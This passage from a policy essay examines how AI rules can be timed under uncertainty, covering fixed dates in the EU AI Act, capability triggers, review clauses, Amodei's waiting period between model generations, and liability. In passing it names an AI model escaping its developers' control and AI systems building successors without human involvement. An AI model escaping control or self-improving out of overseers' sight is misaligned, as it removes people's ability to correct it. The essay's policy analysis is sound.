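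The strongest objection to Ord's portfolio depends little on dates. One reader gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. This reader argued that work aimed at early arrival does more good per hour because few people are doing it yet, it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. The reader also thought that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late date helps little if AI comes early.

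These probabilities alone don't justify dropping slow projects. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 50% chance that AI arrives within five years leaves a 33% chance that it takes longer than eight. In the foundation's example, that makes the best split almost exactly half and half. But if good done before an early arrival counts three times as much as good done before a late one, the best amount for training falls from $5 million to $1.5 million. The size of that multiplier matters at least as much to what people should do as the dates Ord and his critic disagree about.

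Ord accepts part of the argument, agreeing that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later. Another reader doubted that acting on early dates is harmless if the dates are wrong, because AI companies also use belief in early dates to justify pushing ahead. Public confidence in early dates could also damage safety advocates' credibility. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people took *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, for a prediction when it was an illustration.

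If most people in the field already work on early arrival, the next person may do more good elsewhere, even if work on early arrival gets a multiplier of three. Ord suspects that most people do work on early arrival, but says it is hard to know how the field's work is divided. Funders could find out by asking the people they fund when they expect their projects to be useful.

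## AI rules tied to dates, triggers and reviews

Lawmakers know no better than safety researchers when AI will become dangerous, and laws are harder to revise than research plans. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

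In the middle of a transition, both halves still apply, but more weakly. By year 15, 40 bakeries in the bakery town run their mixers before dawn, so the council knows how loud they are, and bakers have bought only half of the mixers the town will ever own. But if the council takes three years to pass a noise rule, the town will have 61 mixers, and more than half of the bakers who could still have bought a quiet machine will have bought a loud one.

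The worst harms that people fear from AI may give less warning than noisy mixers, which bring the council one complaint, then ten, then forty. An AI model that escaped its developers' control could do great damage before anyone had seen a smaller case. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that if AI transforms society within years, today's policy decisions matter disproportionately.

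### Fixed dates

The simplest rule takes effect on a date written into the law. Lawmakers have to forecast when people will need the rule and when companies and regulators will be able to follow it. The European Union misjudged when companies and regulators would be ready.

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Lawmakers set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. But the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to comply weren't ready, and many countries were late in choosing the authorities that would check compliance.

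In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed replacing the dates with a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a rule into force. The high-risk duties would start once standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the trigger and kept those two dates, which the Council of the EU's *Timeline* describes as a fixed timeline. The first date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as education, migration and employment, and the second covers AI in products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

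The EU postponed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed late standards and national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. AI's progress had not made the duties less necessary. The original forecast failed because committees and governments worked more slowly than planned, and the Commission could see this at least nine months before the deadline.

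A fixed date still has an advantage over the trigger the Commission proposed, because companies know when they have to be ready. But companies that saw lawmakers move the old date at the last minute have less reason to prepare for the new ones, especially if they had already paid to comply on time. The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. If the bakery town's council exempted existing mixers, postponing its rule by 16 months would exempt about ten more loud mixers if the rule was due in year 15, and one more if it was due in year 5.

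### Triggers

A trigger saves a rule's designers from having to guess a date, but they need a measurement that rises with the danger, a threshold that leaves enough time to act, someone to check the measurement, and a consequence agreed in advance.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding what safeguards its models need, contains triggers of this kind. The 2025 version committed the company to stronger safeguards if it developed AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would cross this threshold if one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. The company measured progress by the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, and estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years' growth in one would therefore be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

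The speed of research is hard to measure, as METR found with Anthropic's July 2026 models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold at twice the normal speed falls inside that range, so nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic has crossed it.

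Even a perfect measurement would leave room for argument about whether Anthropic has crossed a twofold threshold. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration. On that guess, progress is twice as fast overall but only about 1.7 times as fast because of AI, so the answer depends on which number the company uses. Anthropic also writes the thresholds, judges its own models against them and can revise them, as it has several times.

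A more concrete measurement would leave less to judgement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next,

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always assigns the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below some level of perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

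Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other ways of slowing AI would work better. Pachocki himself had listed four problems with it: companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity has no direct link to what a model can do in practice, it misses improvements made after the first stage of training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat, since they could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. If one word in 200 contained a Z and the model gave each of those words a probability of one in a billion, its perplexity would be about 10% worse, although it could do almost everything as well as before.

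A trigger can also fail because it is tied to a national total, which can hide concentrated damage. Molly Kinder, who studies work and AI, estimates that the United States lost about 8 million manufacturing jobs over three decades, while the economy added more than five times as many jobs overall. Addiction and family breakdown followed in many of the towns that lost factories. A trigger tied to national employment would never have gone off. Kinder thinks the damage from AI may also be concentrated, this time among office workers, while the national figures stay mostly fine.

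### Thirty months of warning

A trigger has to leave officials enough time to act before the harm occurs. If they need 12 months to establish that its condition has been met and 18 months to pass and enforce a rule, the condition has to be met at least 30 months before the harm. Recognizing a change can take longer than 12 months, as it did in the 1990s, when forecasters took about five years to recognize faster productivity growth.

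In Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, the amount by which programmers' uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months, until uplift reaches 20 and AI can replace them. If the rule has to be in place by then, the threshold is

1 + 19 / 2^(months needed / 5)

| Months to detect | Months to act | Total | Uplift at which the trigger has to go off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 2.0 |
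| 12 | 6 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9.3 |

On these estimates the AI was 21 months away in August, so a trigger that had to go off 30 months ahead should have done so around November 2025. Almost nobody would have accepted it as a warning. An uplift of 1.3 is barely above what METR measured and far below what Anthropic's staff reported, so whether the trigger had been met would have depended on whom the officials asked. Lowering a threshold gives more time to respond but also makes false alarms more likely.

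The table also shows that a trigger still requires forecasting, because its designers have to predict how long the technology will take to get from the threshold to the harm. If they expect the amount above 1 to double every ten months, they will set the 30-month trigger at 3.4. If it actually doubles every five months, they will have only 15 months.

Forecasts of when an AI capability will arrive can change within a few months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo among them, all expected it to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A government that began a 30-month process that day would finish in May 2029.

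Governments often take longer than 30 months. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for stand-alone systems will begin more than six and a half years later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Companies can move faster. On 29 September 2026, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves, though they can also abandon such promises quickly.

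### Reviews and expiry dates

Lawmakers can instead require reviews of a rule at set intervals, or let it lapse unless they renew it. They then need to know how often to review the rule, but not what will change. They also need reviewers who can get good evidence, and enough votes to act on the findings.

Article 112 of the AI Act is such a clause. It requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of banned uses of AI. In July 2026 the EU added to the list systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. In the amending regulation's preamble, lawmakers cited the review clause and how widely such systems had come to be used since the Act passed.

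The new ban shows that lawmakers can amend a law to cover a use it had left out, but it is weaker evidence that the yearly review works. The Commission's summary of its November 2025 proposal contained no new ban. Lawmakers added one while they were already amending the Act to postpone the high-risk duties. Without that bill, a ban would have had to wait for another bill, even if a review had found the same problem.

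Expiry dates force a decision, but lawmakers may renew a rule out of habit. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but the US Congress made 14 of them permanent in early 2006. For AI safety rules, the greater danger may be that they lapse because lawmakers can't agree to renew them.

Illinois combines a fixed date with repeated checks. A law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced AI to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state had required this. The first audit will come too late for the change Lifland and colleagues expect if they are right about 2027, but auditors will have had more than twenty years of practice if the experts who predict 2050 are right.

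A year is a long time between audits of a fast-moving technology, though. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold in that time. An auditor who finds a model safe in January can't say much about the models a company will be using in December.

### A wait between model generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes a rule that would limit the pace of AI development without anyone having to forecast a date. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors with no human involvement or understanding. The legislation he outlines would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent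 evaluators working inside AI companies.

During the wait, researchers have to use an older model. If a model's contribution to research doubles every five months, one that is 60 days old contributes about 24% less than the newest. This slows progress, which narrows the gap to about 20%, so each doubling takes a little over six months. The wait adds about five months over the 4.25 doublings between Kokotajlo's August estimate and an AI that can replace programmers. A 14-day wait adds about 40 days. This rough calculation assumes that all progress comes from AI, so it probably overstates the delay.

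More detailed models give similar answers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the takeoff model built by Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, so their result doesn't independently confirm its estimates.

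Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It has also put off training its next model by six weeks, which the AI Futures Project estimates will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the six weeks, and it can use what it learns when training starts. A 14-day wait delays AI more because the company repeats it for every model. The six weeks may still be useful if staff spend them improving safeguards.

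In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock point out that the waits Amodei proposes would not provide that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

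The wait also depends on measurement, since somebody has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could release many improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait. An agency could account for this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed its wait, but it would need a reliable measure of capability, and METR's difficulties suggest it might not have one.

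### Who can afford the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses making small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

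The arithmetic supports him on audits and risk assessments. If they cost a company $20 million a year, that is 40% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.02% of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning by July. Lawmakers can avoid much of this burden by exempting small companies, as Illinois does by limiting audits to large developers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and modify, so an exemption leaves some of the risk in place.

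The waiting period applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it restrains the leading companies most and gives their rivals time to catch up. It would be an odd rule for Amodei to choose if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's lead. A leading company could still gain from a law that slowed everyone equally and preserved the ranking.

Sacks would rather make companies pay for the harm their products do. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen strict product liability, with rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability needs no date or threshold, and it lets companies, which know their products best, decide which precautions are worth taking. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has too little reason to prevent such disasters.

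### Adaptive planning

People who plan for floods and climate change have faced the same problem for longer. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes an approach in which planners test a plan against thousands of simulated futures instead of starting from the most likely one. They look for the futures in which the plan fails and change it until it does tolerably well in most of the simulations.

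Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, turn this into a map of decisions. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough, and which other actions would still be available then. Suppose a dike can cope with 50 cm of sea-level rise, so it lasts 100 years if the sea rises 5 mm a year and 50 years if it rises 10 mm a year. The planners must monitor the sea level, but they don't need to know the rate in advance. If a replacement takes 20 years to build, they have to start when the sea has risen 40 cm in the slow case and 30 cm in the fast one.

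An AI regulator working this way would begin with measures that are useful however fast AI advances, such as audits and incident reports. It would also write stricter rules in advance, to take effect under stated conditions. Kinder makes a similar case for what she calls "no regrets" policies, such as strengthening unemployment insurance, which in the United States typically runs out after six months and doesn't cover everyone. She complains that people in Silicon Valley dismiss such measures as premature because they expect to skip straight to abundance.

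Writing rules in advance also partly solves the lead-time problem, since officials can spend the 18 months on legislation before the trigger is met. Critics of adaptive planning object that waiting for evidence may mean acting too late. Whether they are right depends on how bad the harm would be. In this hypothetical example, a rule costs 10 units, preparing it in advance costs 1 unit, and there is a 20% chance that the harm is coming.

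| Plan | Chance the rule is too late, if the harm is coming | Expected cost if the harm costs 100 | Expected cost if the harm costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for the trigger, unprepared | 70% | 16 | 142 |
| Prepare, then wait for the trigger | 20% | 7 | 43 |

When the harm is 100, preparing and waiting has the lowest expected loss. When it is 1,000, imposing the rule now has a much lower expected loss, and waiting would be better only if the trigger were late less than 3.5% of the time. No current measurement of AI is nearly that reliable.

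The table assumes that a rule written now would work. If officials who don't yet understand the danger have only a 50% chance of writing a rule that prevents it, imposing the rule now costs 110 when the harm costs 1,000, and preparing and waiting is again cheaper. Their lack of knowledge is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. It is a stronger objection to detailed technical rules than to simple ones such as a pause, which people can impose without knowing exactly what could go wrong.

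Lifland wants to start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He would then negotiate an international slowdown and prevent the most dangerous systems from being built until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. The leaders of OpenAI have proposed a milder plan of the same kind, in which companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of capability. Under both plans, restrictions apply until there is evidence of safety, so slow measurement would delay AI's benefits instead of allowing harm.

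Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. If negotiations fail, Lifland would address the worry about authoritarian states by resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. That plan also needs a trigger, because someone would have to recognize that China was determined to race, and how close it was, before the American lead ran out.
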